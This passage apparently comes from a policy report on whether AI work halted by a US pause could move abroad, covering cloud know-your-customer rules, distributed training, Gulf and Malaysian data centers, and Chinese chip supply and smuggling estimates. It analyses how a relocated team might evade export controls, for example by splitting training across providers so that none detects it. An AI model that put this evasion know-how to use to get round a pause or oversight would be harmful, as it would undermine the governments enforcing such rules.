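To enforce a ban on renting cloud capacity, a government has to know who the customers are. "Know your customer" rules have for decades required banks to confirm a client's identity and find out who owns a client company. Cloud providers have mostly not faced such requirements. The Biden administration proposed them for the cloud industry, but they were still only a proposal in December 2024, according to The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024). ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without these requirements the US government cannot know how much American computing power China uses, or how Chinese companies get around the existing rules.

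The November rule requires foreign data centers that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran and similar countries to identify the end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Data centers without such customers are exempt, so a team of Americans with a Gulf sponsor that rented from one would not appear in those records.

The Remote Access Security Act, now before the Senate, could cover relocated teams better. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. The act would let BIS control foreign persons' remote use of anything subject to US export rules, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains. Under those rules, a company registered in Abu Dhabi is a foreign person even if Americans founded it and work there. BIS could therefore require a license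 for the company's use of American chips, wherever the chips are, without proving a link to China. An American company that stayed at home and rented capacity abroad would not be a foreign person, so the pause itself would have to forbid that. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* predicts that the act would also require stricter identity checks.

To be useful in a pause, an operator's checks would have to cover who the customer is, who owns it, where its money comes from, who its senior researchers are, and what it plans to run. The operator can partly verify the planned use without reading any private data, because it knows how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and how they are connected. Ten thousand linked chips running at a steady load for two months are probably training a model. But experiments split among several providers would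 look like ordinary business to each one, and none would see enough to report them.

Authorities need time to act even on good information. In 2024 the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China. The department asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. ABC News reports that the criminal investigation was still open in November 2026. A relocated project that needs its chips for a year could finish before a case like this ended. Identity checks would slow the project much more if operators had to complete them before the lease began.

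### Training across several sites

A team that cannot rent one large cluster might rent several small ones and train a single model across all of them. Whether this works depends on how often the sites have to exchange model updates.

In ordinary training, all the chips combine their results after every step. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, that means moving 2 terabytes between sites, which takes 160 seconds over a connection of 100 gigabits per second. If a run would otherwise complete 100,000 steps in 100 days, each step takes about 86 seconds of computing, so the chips would spend about two-thirds of their time waiting.

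Companies with very fast private connections can avoid most of this delay. Google, for example, trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centers in 2023. A relocated team renting from different owners is unlikely to have such connections, so it would need a training method that requires less communication between sites. DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, lets each site train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites merge their copies. In tests with eight groups of chips, it matched ordinary training with 500 times less communication. In the example above, the sites would train for 12 hours between exchanges, each lasting less than three minutes.

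Those tests used small models of at most 400 million parameters. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on up to 112 H100s on three continents. The chips spent 83 percent of the time computing, or 96 percent when all of them were in the United States, so spreading them out added only modestly to the chip time needed. But the run took only about 6 × 10²² FLOP, about 1,700 times less than 10²⁶. These results are two to three years old, and a skilled team could now do at least as well. They do not show that a frontier model trained this way would be as good as one trained in a single cluster.

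Each site also needs enough memory to hold a full copy of the model and the other values stored during training. At about 16 bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model needs 16 terabytes, or at least 200 H100s. Many ordinary data centers could provide that. A project could then use some of the scattered foreign chips missing from the lists of large sites, but it would have to negotiate with many more providers, any of whom might report it or withdraw.

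Reinforcement learning is easier to divide among sites. Most of its compute goes into generating attempts at tasks, which sites can do independently as long as they receive updated weights now and then. A team that starts with a good open-weight model and improves it this way could use small rented clusters today.

Splitting the work across data centers would not necessarily avoid export controls. The November rule counts linked data centers together, and Morrison Foerster notes that digital links are enough. Sites that merge a model twice a day arguably count as linked. But to enforce such a rule against a relocated team, officials would first have to discover that a dozen tenants in different countries were the same customer.

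## Judging whether Gulf and other new data centers could host the work

A relocated team could avoid nervous cloud companies if a government gave it all or part of a data center. The Gulf states have the money and land for this. They have announced sites much larger than any now running outside the United States, but most of that capacity has not been built yet.

### Converting megawatts to chips

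Developers announce data centers by electrical capacity, so an assessor has to convert that figure into a number of chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's fleet had 1.74 million H100e in 1.9 gigawatts of data centers, or about 0.9 million H100e per gigawatt. At this ratio, a project that aims to match today's models needs 40 to 90 megawatts, and one that aims to keep improving on them needs 110 to 220 megawatts. Leading against strong competitors would take 1.7 to 2.6 gigawatts.

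The ratio is slightly low for a site that opens in 2027, because newer chips do more with the same electricity. Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-controlled AI company, plans to run about 6,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips on 14 megawatts, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). That comes to about 1.1 million H100e per gigawatt. Developers also define capacity differently, with some counting only the power for computing equipment and others including cooling.

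### Discounting the announcements

After announcing a data center, a developer has to build it, connect it to power and fill it with chips it is allowed to buy. Chips already running count in full toward the capacity available for the work. A finished building with power may have working chips within months if the owner can get licenses for them. A site still under construction could take another year or two, and one that has only been announced should count for almost nothing.

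One of the largest data center campuses planned outside the United States is a 5-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi, led by the Emirati AI company G42 and officially announced in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The campus's first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle and other American companies.

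| Status in December 2026 | Power | H100e at the 2025 ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Whole campus, announced | 5 GW | 4.5 million |
| Stargate UAE, construction begun in 2025 | 1 GW | 900,000 |
| Two finished buildings | 200 MW | 180,000 |
| Chips reported running | None | None |

The full campus would hold more computing power than the 3.6 million H100e that were outside the United States and China at the end of 2025. In June 2026, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* reported that the first phase would start operating before the end of the year. By December, G42's data center company, Khazna, had finished the first two buildings but was only starting to test their equipment before regular use, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*.

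Those two buildings are 4 percent of the campus, but they would be enough for a relocated project. With 180,000 H100e at 40 percent utilization, a team could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 16 days. That capacity is also about twice the high estimate of what the team would need to match today's models. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that Khazna will soon deliver a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, another emirate. That site could hold about 90,000 H100e.

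Humain has made much less progress on its plans. It aims to have 3 gigawatts by 2030, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Yet MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026) describes a single 6-gigawatt Humain campus, which a contractor is still helping to plan. At Oxagon on the Red Sea, Humain and the developer DataVolt have begun building 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5 gigawatts, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) reports that the site's first customer, the Dutch cloud company Nebius, has signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 megawatts, and that operations are expected to start in phases from late 2027. In October, Humain was still looking for a builder for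 another 100 megawatts in Riyadh, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026).

Humain's announced chip purchases should be discounted in the same way. In November 2025 Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, and within hours the Commerce Department authorized up to 35,000, according to Hancock (2026) in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*. A year later Humain had a schedule for about 27,000, of which about 21,000 still depended on final agreements. The remaining 6,000, equal to about 15,000 H100e, are 1 percent of the original figure. All 27,000 chips would use 84 megawatts, of which 50 are for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The other 34 megawatts could power about 31,000 H100e, slightly less than a project would need to match today's models.

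A developer's loans can show which shortages it expects. In November 2026 a Saudi state fund agreed to lend Humain up to $293 million for chips that would use 25 megawatts, and up to $373 million for substations and power lines that could serve 1 gigawatt. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) interprets this as a bet that grid connections will become scarcer than chips. Grid construction is better evidence of future capacity than a press release because it takes so long, but Humain would still need to buy chips to use the power.

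### Who would control the machines

G42 owns Stargate UAE, and OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate it. If an American pause binds companies wherever they work, both operators would have to turn away a relocated project. The project would then depend on whatever share of the chips G42 controls.

That share may be small. In May 2025 Reuters reported a draft agreement that would let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies. If the same split applied to the first 200 megawatts, G42 would control about 36,000 H100e, barely enough to match today's models. At the full gigawatt, it would control 180,000 H100e, enough to keep improving on them.

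The chip license used to be Washington's strongest control over this share. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or about 88,000 H100e each if both could buy the full number. But in July 2026 the department exempted the UAE, though not Saudi Arabia. The UAE's government and certain companies can now receive advanced chips without a license, and G42 can do so for at least nine months, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*. The change also lifted limits on American companies that plan data centers in the UAE.

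For now, G42 could probably import chips and rent them to a team of American researchers without breaking any export rule, unless the conditions of its exemption forbid it. The November rule on remote access would not apply, since the team would have no Chinese parent company. The Jerusalem Post reports that Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become an American company owned mostly by American investors. Congress might therefore soon have more direct control over G42, and a pause could apply to it too.

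If Washington withdrew its support, it could stop shipments of new chips within weeks, but the installed machines would keep running. Meta's account of training Llama 3 in 2024 suggests how fast they would wear out. Faulty chips or chip memory interrupted that run 220 times in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, equivalent to about 9 percent of the chips in a year. Engineers can fix many such faults with a restart, so a host without spare parts might lose less than a tenth of its machines annually. The host would also lose Nvidia's technical support and Oracle's engineers, but a one-year project could manage despite these losses.

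The host could also seize machines that American companies own, because the buildings are on its territory. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy note that a government can more easily regulate and negotiate with a company that has already invested in its country. Seizing the machines in the first two buildings at Stargate UAE might give the host another 144,000 H100e, but it would cause an open break with the United States.

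### What a host would gain and risk

The UAE wants a source of income other than oil. Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, has presented AI services as a possible export business, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). A frontier lab would fit this plan well because the UAE could sell its own models instead of renting out machines for American ones, and a pause would remove the strongest American competitors for a while.

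But few countries have tied their AI plans as closely to the United States as the UAE has. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers in return for American chips. In July 2026 the UAE promised to match its spending at home with further investment in the United States. An American president could freeze those investments in a dispute. The UAE also hosts American troops, who matter more to it now that Iran has attacked its territory.

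The Emirati government is therefore unlikely to host a relocated lab if the White House firmly objects. It might well do so if the White House chose not to object, for example because Congress had imposed the pause against the president's wishes. Saudi Arabia is in a similar position but has fewer chips to offer.

### How the war changed the plans

The war began in February 2026 with American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran, which retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still not back to normal in September. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has also been attacked.

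Six people told Reuters that the UAE is revising the 5-gigawatt project as a result. The first phase will probably go ahead with added protection, while the rest becomes a network of data centers around the country. Officials are considering underground halls, sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, interceptors against drones and missiles, and blast-resistant concrete. Reuters could not establish how close they are to a final plan. G42 says work is progressing as planned, and Nvidia says its plans for the region "have not changed" (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*). The Reuters account is more believable because both companies need to reassure customers and investors.

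Scattering the UAE's remaining 4 gigawatts over twenty 200-megawatt sites would hardly affect a project with modest aims, because one such site is big enough to match today's models or keep improving on them. Taking the lead would require linking several sites with very fast connections. Underground halls would make chips harder to count from satellite images, though substations and cooling equipment would still be visible.

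Insurance may be a bigger problem for private investors. By one estimate that Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy cite, the price of $100 million of war coverage in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million, or 5 percent of the amount covered. In their scenario for a long war, they assume a yearly premium of only 1 percent of a data center's capital cost. If insurers kept charging 5 percent, the war would hurt the Gulf's appeal much more than the scenario suggests. A government, though, could do without insurance and bear the losses itself.

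Electricity limits how much computing the Gulf can host in total. At full capacity, the Abu Dhabi campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). Its first 200 megawatts would equal only about 1 percent of that demand, so a power shortage would not stop a relocated project of that size.

### How long a new site takes

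Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy modeled the economics of a 100-megawatt AI data center in ten countries. Such a site would hold about 90,000 H100e, slightly more than the high estimate of what is needed to match today's models. In their model, time to power, the months between a project's approval and its first running chips, affects the project's value more than electricity prices, taxes or construction costs. A one-year delay would cost an American site $543 million, while a doubling of electricity prices would cost it $441 million. The delay costs so much because the owner loses a year of renting out chips at high prices.

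The model's figures leave out the search for a site and the permits that come before approval. They also exclude about a year between the first running chips and full capacity. The table adds that year and assumes approval in December 2026:

| Country | Months to first chips | First chips | Full 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, without war delays | 22 | October 2028 | October 2029 |
| United States | 24 | December 2028 | December 2029 |
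| UAE, short war | 28 | April 2029 | April 2030 |
| UAE, long war | 34 | October 2029 | October 2030 |
| Britain | 34 | October 2029 | October 2030 |
| South Korea | 40 | April 2030 | April 2031 |
| Germany | 42 | June 2030 | June 2031 |

The UAE can build data centers quickly because its officials can order state-owned utilities to serve AI projects first. But its figure is based largely on Stargate UAE, and Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy are less confident in their estimates for other countries than in their US estimate.

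A determined host could beat these times. OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, had its first phase running 13 to 16 months after work began, and Amazon had nearly 500 megawatts ready for Anthropic in Indiana within 18 months. In 2024 xAI had 100,000 chips running at Colossus 1 in about four months, using an existing factory building and mobile gas generators. A Gulf state with an empty industrial building and spare gas might try the same. The state would need generators, though, and GE Vernova, an American company and one of the largest makers of gas turbines, is sold out through 2028, although smaller turbines are available sooner.

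Algorithmic progress makes a new site less useful for matching today's models. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling sixfold a year, the requirement of 83,000 H100e will drop to about 3,000 by October 2028. If it only halves each year, the requirement will drop to 23,000. A team that wants to match today's models would do better to rent chips now or wait than to build. New construction mainly helps a project that wants to go beyond today's models, and only if the pause outlasts the two or three years it takes to build.

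Sites already under construction when a pause begins are a more immediate concern. Epoch AI's median forecast, which Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy cite, is that the first phase in Abu Dhabi will be complete by January 2028. If that holds despite the redesign, the UAE could have 900,000 H100e at one site a little over a year from now.

### Other possible hosts

Malaysia is ahead of the Gulf. Its Nusajaya site had about 280,000 H100e running in June 2026, more than the first two Abu Dhabi buildings are likely to hold. New data centers in Malaysia can get a grid connection in less than three years. The November rule may push out Chinese tenants and free space for a relocated team, but would also make it harder for a foreign-owned lab to bring in new chips.

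India generates about 1,900 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, more than twice as much as all the Gulf monarchies together. The government also offers foreign data center operators a twenty-year tax holiday. But building there is slow. The American company Colt opened a 100-megawatt data center six years after buying land in Mumbai, and Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that a site using the Indian grid would take 39 months to reach first chips. In their model, India would rank above the United States if it could build as fast as the UAE.

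South Korea has skilled engineers and a large chip industry, but its grid is slow to expand. More than half of its recent power upgrades have run late, and one transmission line to the capital region is eight years behind schedule.

Most countries in the model other than the slowest need two to three years. Canada's hydroelectric power and cool climate make it attractive, but it depends so heavily on trade with the United States that it would find American pressure hard to resist.

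Norway offers similar advantages and has a government pension fund twice the size of Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, so it could easily pay for a project. In 2025 OpenAI, Nscale and the Norwegian company Aker announced a 230-megawatt data center near Narvik. At the 2025 ratio the data center would hold about 207,000 H100e, but a relocated team would have to displace the customers its owners are building it for.

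Brazil's largest plan shows why announced capacity should be discounted. In 2024 Scala Data Centers proposed an "AI City" in southern Brazil with up to 4.75 gigawatts, but the first phase was 54 megawatts, enough for about 49,000 H100e. Brazil is also among the five countries where the November rule requires licenses for companies without an American parent.

France may be quicker than any of these except Malaysia. The government has identified four sites beside power stations that allow "almost immediate grid connection", and twelve others have land-use permits. Under current rules, a French host would not need an American license for its chips. The European Union's plan for up to five sites with about 100,000 chips each was far slower, and construction had not begun more than a year after the plan was announced.

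### The American debate over building abroad

Supporters of building in the Gulf argue that the United States cannot host all the data centers its companies want. New American power sources took an average of five years to connect to the grid in 2023, up from less than two in the early 2000s. Several states are considering bills to block data centers. Gulf governments can override such opposition, and their location would let American companies serve Europe, Africa and the rest of the Middle East. When the Commerce Department gave the UAE easier access to chips, it cited the two countries' military partnership and Emirati promises to prevent the chips from being diverted.

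Critics doubt that the chips would be safe in the UAE. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, said that the UAE being a great partner against Iran does not show that it can keep a data center secure. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove objected to financial ties between President Trump and Sheikh Tahnoon, the Emirati national security adviser who controls G42. The White House denies any conflict of interest. Her objection matters for a pause because the president would decide whether to cut G42 off.

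Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy want the United States to work with the Gulf without relying on it too much. They cite its ties to China, its governments' interest in using AI for surveillance, and the attacks on Amazon's data centers. They would rather spread the buildout among democracies, steering investment there through preferential access to chips. They oppose a moratorium on American data centers because they believe it would give authoritarian governments the lead in AI.

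Both camps favor more American-backed computing capacity abroad, and their arguments are mostly about competition with China. The choice of host also matters for a pause. Democracies, especially those with their own AI safety institutes, may be more willing to join one, but Washington would find it harder to threaten them if they refused. The Gulf states may be less willing, but they depend more on American approval for each new delivery of chips. Before any pause begins, the Commerce Department could make their access to chips conditional on agreeing to refuse customers whose work a pause has halted. It will have a chance to do so around April 2027, when the nine months guaranteed to G42 run out.

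## Judging whether China could host the work

Malaysia and the Gulf states can add little computing power without American chips. But China has its own chip industry and its own frontier labs, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Despite American chip controls, it had computing power equivalent to about 2 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. A threat to cut off American chips would worry Beijing less than it would worry Abu Dhabi, because Washington has already cut China off from most of them.

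American license requirements for Chinese companies apply wherever those companies buy or rent advanced chips, so a team that set up a company in China would have to rely on chips inside the country.

### Relocation and continued Chinese work

Suppose a pause halts 100 American projects, and two of them restart in China, where local labs continue 15 projects. China then has 17 frontier projects, but the leakage rate is 2 percent, because the 15 local projects would have existed without the pause.

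Debates about a pause often treat these effects as one. Dario Amodei's argument that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues is about the 15. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that argument but calls Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would cover, how large it would be and how long it would last.

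Only an agreement with Beijing or tighter chip limits could slow the 15 Chinese projects. Chip limits would also reduce relocation, since they would leave less computing capacity for arriving teams.

If American frontier work halted, Chinese labs could probably catch up within a year, since the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trail the best closed ones by about four months. Going further would be harder. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone had nearly as much computing capacity as all of China at the end of 2025, and Chinese labs would have no new American models to learn from.

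### How Epoch AI estimated smuggling

Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 H100 equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of the country's compute. Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways, from the chips diverted from legitimate supply chains and from the chips reaching users in China.

The supply-side estimate starts with indictments and news reports from 2024 and 2025, which allege that about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, were diverted. Two cases make up nine-tenths of that. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, and Megaspeed, a Singapore company, appears to have about 50,000 fewer chips in its data centers than it imported. Epoch AI reduces the total to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raises it to allow for undetected smuggling. It assumes that investigators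 and journalists have found about a quarter of all diverted chips, though the share could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent. The resulting estimate is 530,000 H100e.

The other estimate starts with the dealers who sell the chips in China. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that 38 to 150 dealers each sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips. It uses wider ranges for 2025 and adds about a fifth for buyers who import chips without a dealer, which gives 700,000 H100e. Epoch AI then combines the two estimates, giving more weight to the first, to get the central figure of 660,000 and a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

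The two results are close, but this only weakly confirms them, because both have very wide ranges and draw on some of the same news reports. ChinaTalk's earlier estimate of 452,000 H100e is not independent either, because it builds on a study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI borrowed that study's method for the dealer market. Most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, which Epoch AI bases partly on how often authorities catch tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the top of the range is right, China had nearly 3 million H100e at the end of 2025 and had smuggled in more than half of them.

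A relocated team could buy from the same dealers, since selling these chips is legal inside China. One broker arranged an order of 2,400 chips for $120 million, or $50,000 each. The Financial Times reported that dealers sold more than $1 billion of chips in about three months of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to roughly 44,000 H100e. By the low estimate, a project would need 35,000 H100e to match today's models, which is most of what the whole market sold in that period. The team could probably buy enough chips for experiments, but it would struggle to assemble a large cluster of matching machines.

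### How much Huawei can make

Washington has less power over chips made in China for Huawei, the country's leading AI chip designer. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100e. Nvidia will produce 23 million H100e, so Huawei's output will be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's.

Huawei also still depends on foreign parts. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly, and China has only begun to make HBM in quantity. The table divides Huawei's 2026 output by the source of its memory, counting a 910C as 0.76 H100e and a 950 as about 0.5:

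| Chip | Number | H100e | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 | Slower type, probably Chinese |
| 910C | 430,000 | 330,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Chinese companies bought more than 10 million foreign memory stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out this year. Huawei's 950PR uses Chinese memory, but Huawei designed it for reading users' prompts, and its slow memory probably makes it a poor choice for training. The other new chips with Chinese memory would provide about 120,000 H100 equivalents for training in 2026, and the United States cannot cut off their memory supply. A project to match today's models would need between 29 and 69 percent of that capacity.

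Epoch AI expects Huawei, using only Chinese memory, to make about 1 million H100e in 2028, or about 1 percent of Nvidia's output. That could supply several projects that aim to keep improving on today's models, but one project needs 1.5 to 2.3 million to lead against strong competitors. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030 under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production.

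American policy could also increase China's supply. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that if the United States sold China 3 million H200s in one year, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so sales on that scale would more than double China's late-2025 stock. But the Commerce Department can keep sales far lower.

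### The largest Chinese sites

One of China's largest AI data centers is Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates its size from satellite images. Cottier and Bye identified the cooling units on each building and estimated the electrical power of the computers inside from how much heat the units could remove. Water vapor and the blur of moving fans showed which buildings were running. They used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips each building probably contained, assuming a four-month delay between sale and use.

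Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* concludes that the Horinger site has about 105,000 910C chips and 8,000 older chips in operation. Their combined computing power is equal to that of 81,000 H100s (H100e), with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Only two of the other Chinese sites reviewed are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger's capacity, which is projected to reach 104,000 H100e by late December and 141,000 in early 2028.

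Horinger is therefore about as large as Batam in Indonesia, and on paper it has nearly enough chips to match today's models, even if that takes the high estimate of 83,000. It uses 170 megawatts, about twice as much power per H100e as OpenAI's fleet. This inefficiency matters less than it would in America because Inner Mongolia has surplus wind and solar power.

### Whether Chinese chips can do the work

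DeepSeek now uses Huawei chips to serve its customers. In December 2026 it published the code that runs its V4.1 Flash model on them, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026) reports DeepSeek's claim that the system handles large-scale live traffic and starts answering half of all requests within 277 milliseconds. This is good evidence that the chips can serve users at scale.

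Training is harder, because one failed chip can delay thousands of others. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it has since trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) finds the claim technically feasible and estimates that the run took 33 days and about 10²⁵ FLOP. That is about a tenth of the compute in the 10²⁶ FLOP example, and LongCat performs below the leading models.

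Cunningham also estimates that an Nvidia GB300 does eight to ten times as much training work as Huawei's 910C or 950DT. If a GB300 counts as 2.5 H100e, each Huawei chip does the training work of 0.25 to 0.31 H100s, less than half of what the 910C's peak speed suggests. Horinger's 105,000 910Cs would then do the training work of 26,000 to 33,000 H100s, slightly fewer than the low estimate of the number needed to match today's models.

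A team could make up for weaker chips by using more of them or taking longer. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips could finish a run the size of Kimi K3's, about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, in 49 days. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 200 days. Cunningham estimates that a whole program on K3's scale, including experiments, would need 50,000 to 100,000 of these chips for much of a year. That is a sixth to a third of the 950DTs Huawei is likely to make in 2026.

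Experts disagree about Huawei's software. Epoch AI considers it years behind Nvidia's, while *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) calls the Huawei ecosystem "already mature" and predicts that DeepSeek will rely mainly on it by 2027 or 2028. Both may be right, because the software may be further along for serving models to users than for training them. Shan and Patel tested the 950PR, a chip for serving, and the strongest results so far are also in serving, while nobody has shown a frontier-scale training run on Huawei chips.

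### Spare chips and skilled people

Arriving researchers would find few idle chips. China Money Network's *China's Data Center Boom* (2026) reports that customers have booked the entire first phase of one of the world's largest planned data center campuses, in Ulanqab, another city in Inner Mongolia, and that Chinese companies still have trouble getting the best chips. Shan and Patel write that DeepSeek cannot buy the compute it needs. In a leaked conversation with investors, DeepSeek's founder reportedly put the company's allocation of Huawei chips at about 16,000, equal to some 4,000 of Nvidia's recent chips. The November rule will make the shortage worse if Chinese companies that lose rented machines abroad bring their work home.

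A relocated team would therefore have to take chips from someone else, and the effect on frontier AI would depend on who lost them. If the government gave the team 50,000 chips previously used to recommend videos, the world would gain a frontier project. If the chips came from DeepSeek, the team's work would replace DeepSeek's, and the net gain would be only what the newcomers did better. Counting the whole project as leakage would then overstate the harm.

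The newcomers might do much better. Cunningham assumes that a large Huawei cluster makes useful progress between 40 and 75 percent of the time and loses the rest to failures, restarts and communication delays. Engineers who moved a cluster from the bottom of that range to the top would nearly double its output without more chips. Meituan trained about 30 percent faster because of how it connected its machines. But American researchers know Nvidia's, Google's and Amazon's chips best, and might need months to become as useful on Huawei's.

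Their knowledge of training methods would be useful immediately. Suppose one of them knows a method that cuts the compute needed for a given result by a third. A lab with 16,000 chips could then do the work of 24,000, and every Chinese lab that learned the method would make the same gain. The halted work would show up as faster progress at existing Chinese labs rather than as a new project, so a count of relocated projects would miss it.

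### What Beijing has said

China's leaders have discussed AI safety with the United States several times this autumn. At the White House on September 24, Xi Jinping told Donald Trump that AI must stay under human control and that the two countries should jointly prevent its misuse, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). The governments then agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* found no major breakthroughs at the summit. In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for talks on "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

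When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi repeated his call for human control and Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said these included keeping humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). None of these statements commits either country to limiting training or deals with researchers who move.

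China would probably continue its own work during an American pause. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Beijing has dismissed some warnings about AI as "fearmongering" and regards calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, has said that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace". There are some signs of greater concern, such as a November essay in the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, which warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. But *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) points out that the essay does not call for slowing down, and Z.ai says it wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

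We can only guess whether the Chinese government would welcome a relocated American team. It might value the prestige and the team's knowledge of how leading labs work, but it might also suspect the newcomers of spying or decide that scarce chips should go to Chinese companies. Hiring twenty specialists into existing Chinese labs would avoid most of these problems, because the labs could watch them closely and would not need another cluster.

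## Weighing computing capacity against skilled staff

Twenty American specialists joining a Chinese lab would bring knowledge but no chips. Three hundred researchers in Abu Dhabi might have all the knowledge they need but only the equivalent of 36,000 H100 chips. Either group's progress would depend on how far skill can make up for a shortage of chips.

The claim to test is that if staff are free to move, the compute available to them determines how much of the halted work continues. This can be true even if people matter a great deal, because it only requires that once a capable team has arrived, more researchers would add little and more chips would add a lot.

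*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, an AI pioneer, who argued that simple methods with more compute have usually beaten methods that build in researchers' own knowledge. More compute also lets researchers test more ideas. But good researchers pick better ideas to test, so they may need fewer tests.

### Substitutes and complements

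Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can largely make up for less of the other. They call them complements if each is of little use without the other. A standard formula covers both cases:

research output = (w × K^r + (1 − w) × L^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

K is the compute available for research and L is the number of researchers, both measured relative to where the lab started. The weight w is the importance of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. When σ equals 1, the formula becomes K^w × L^(1 − w).

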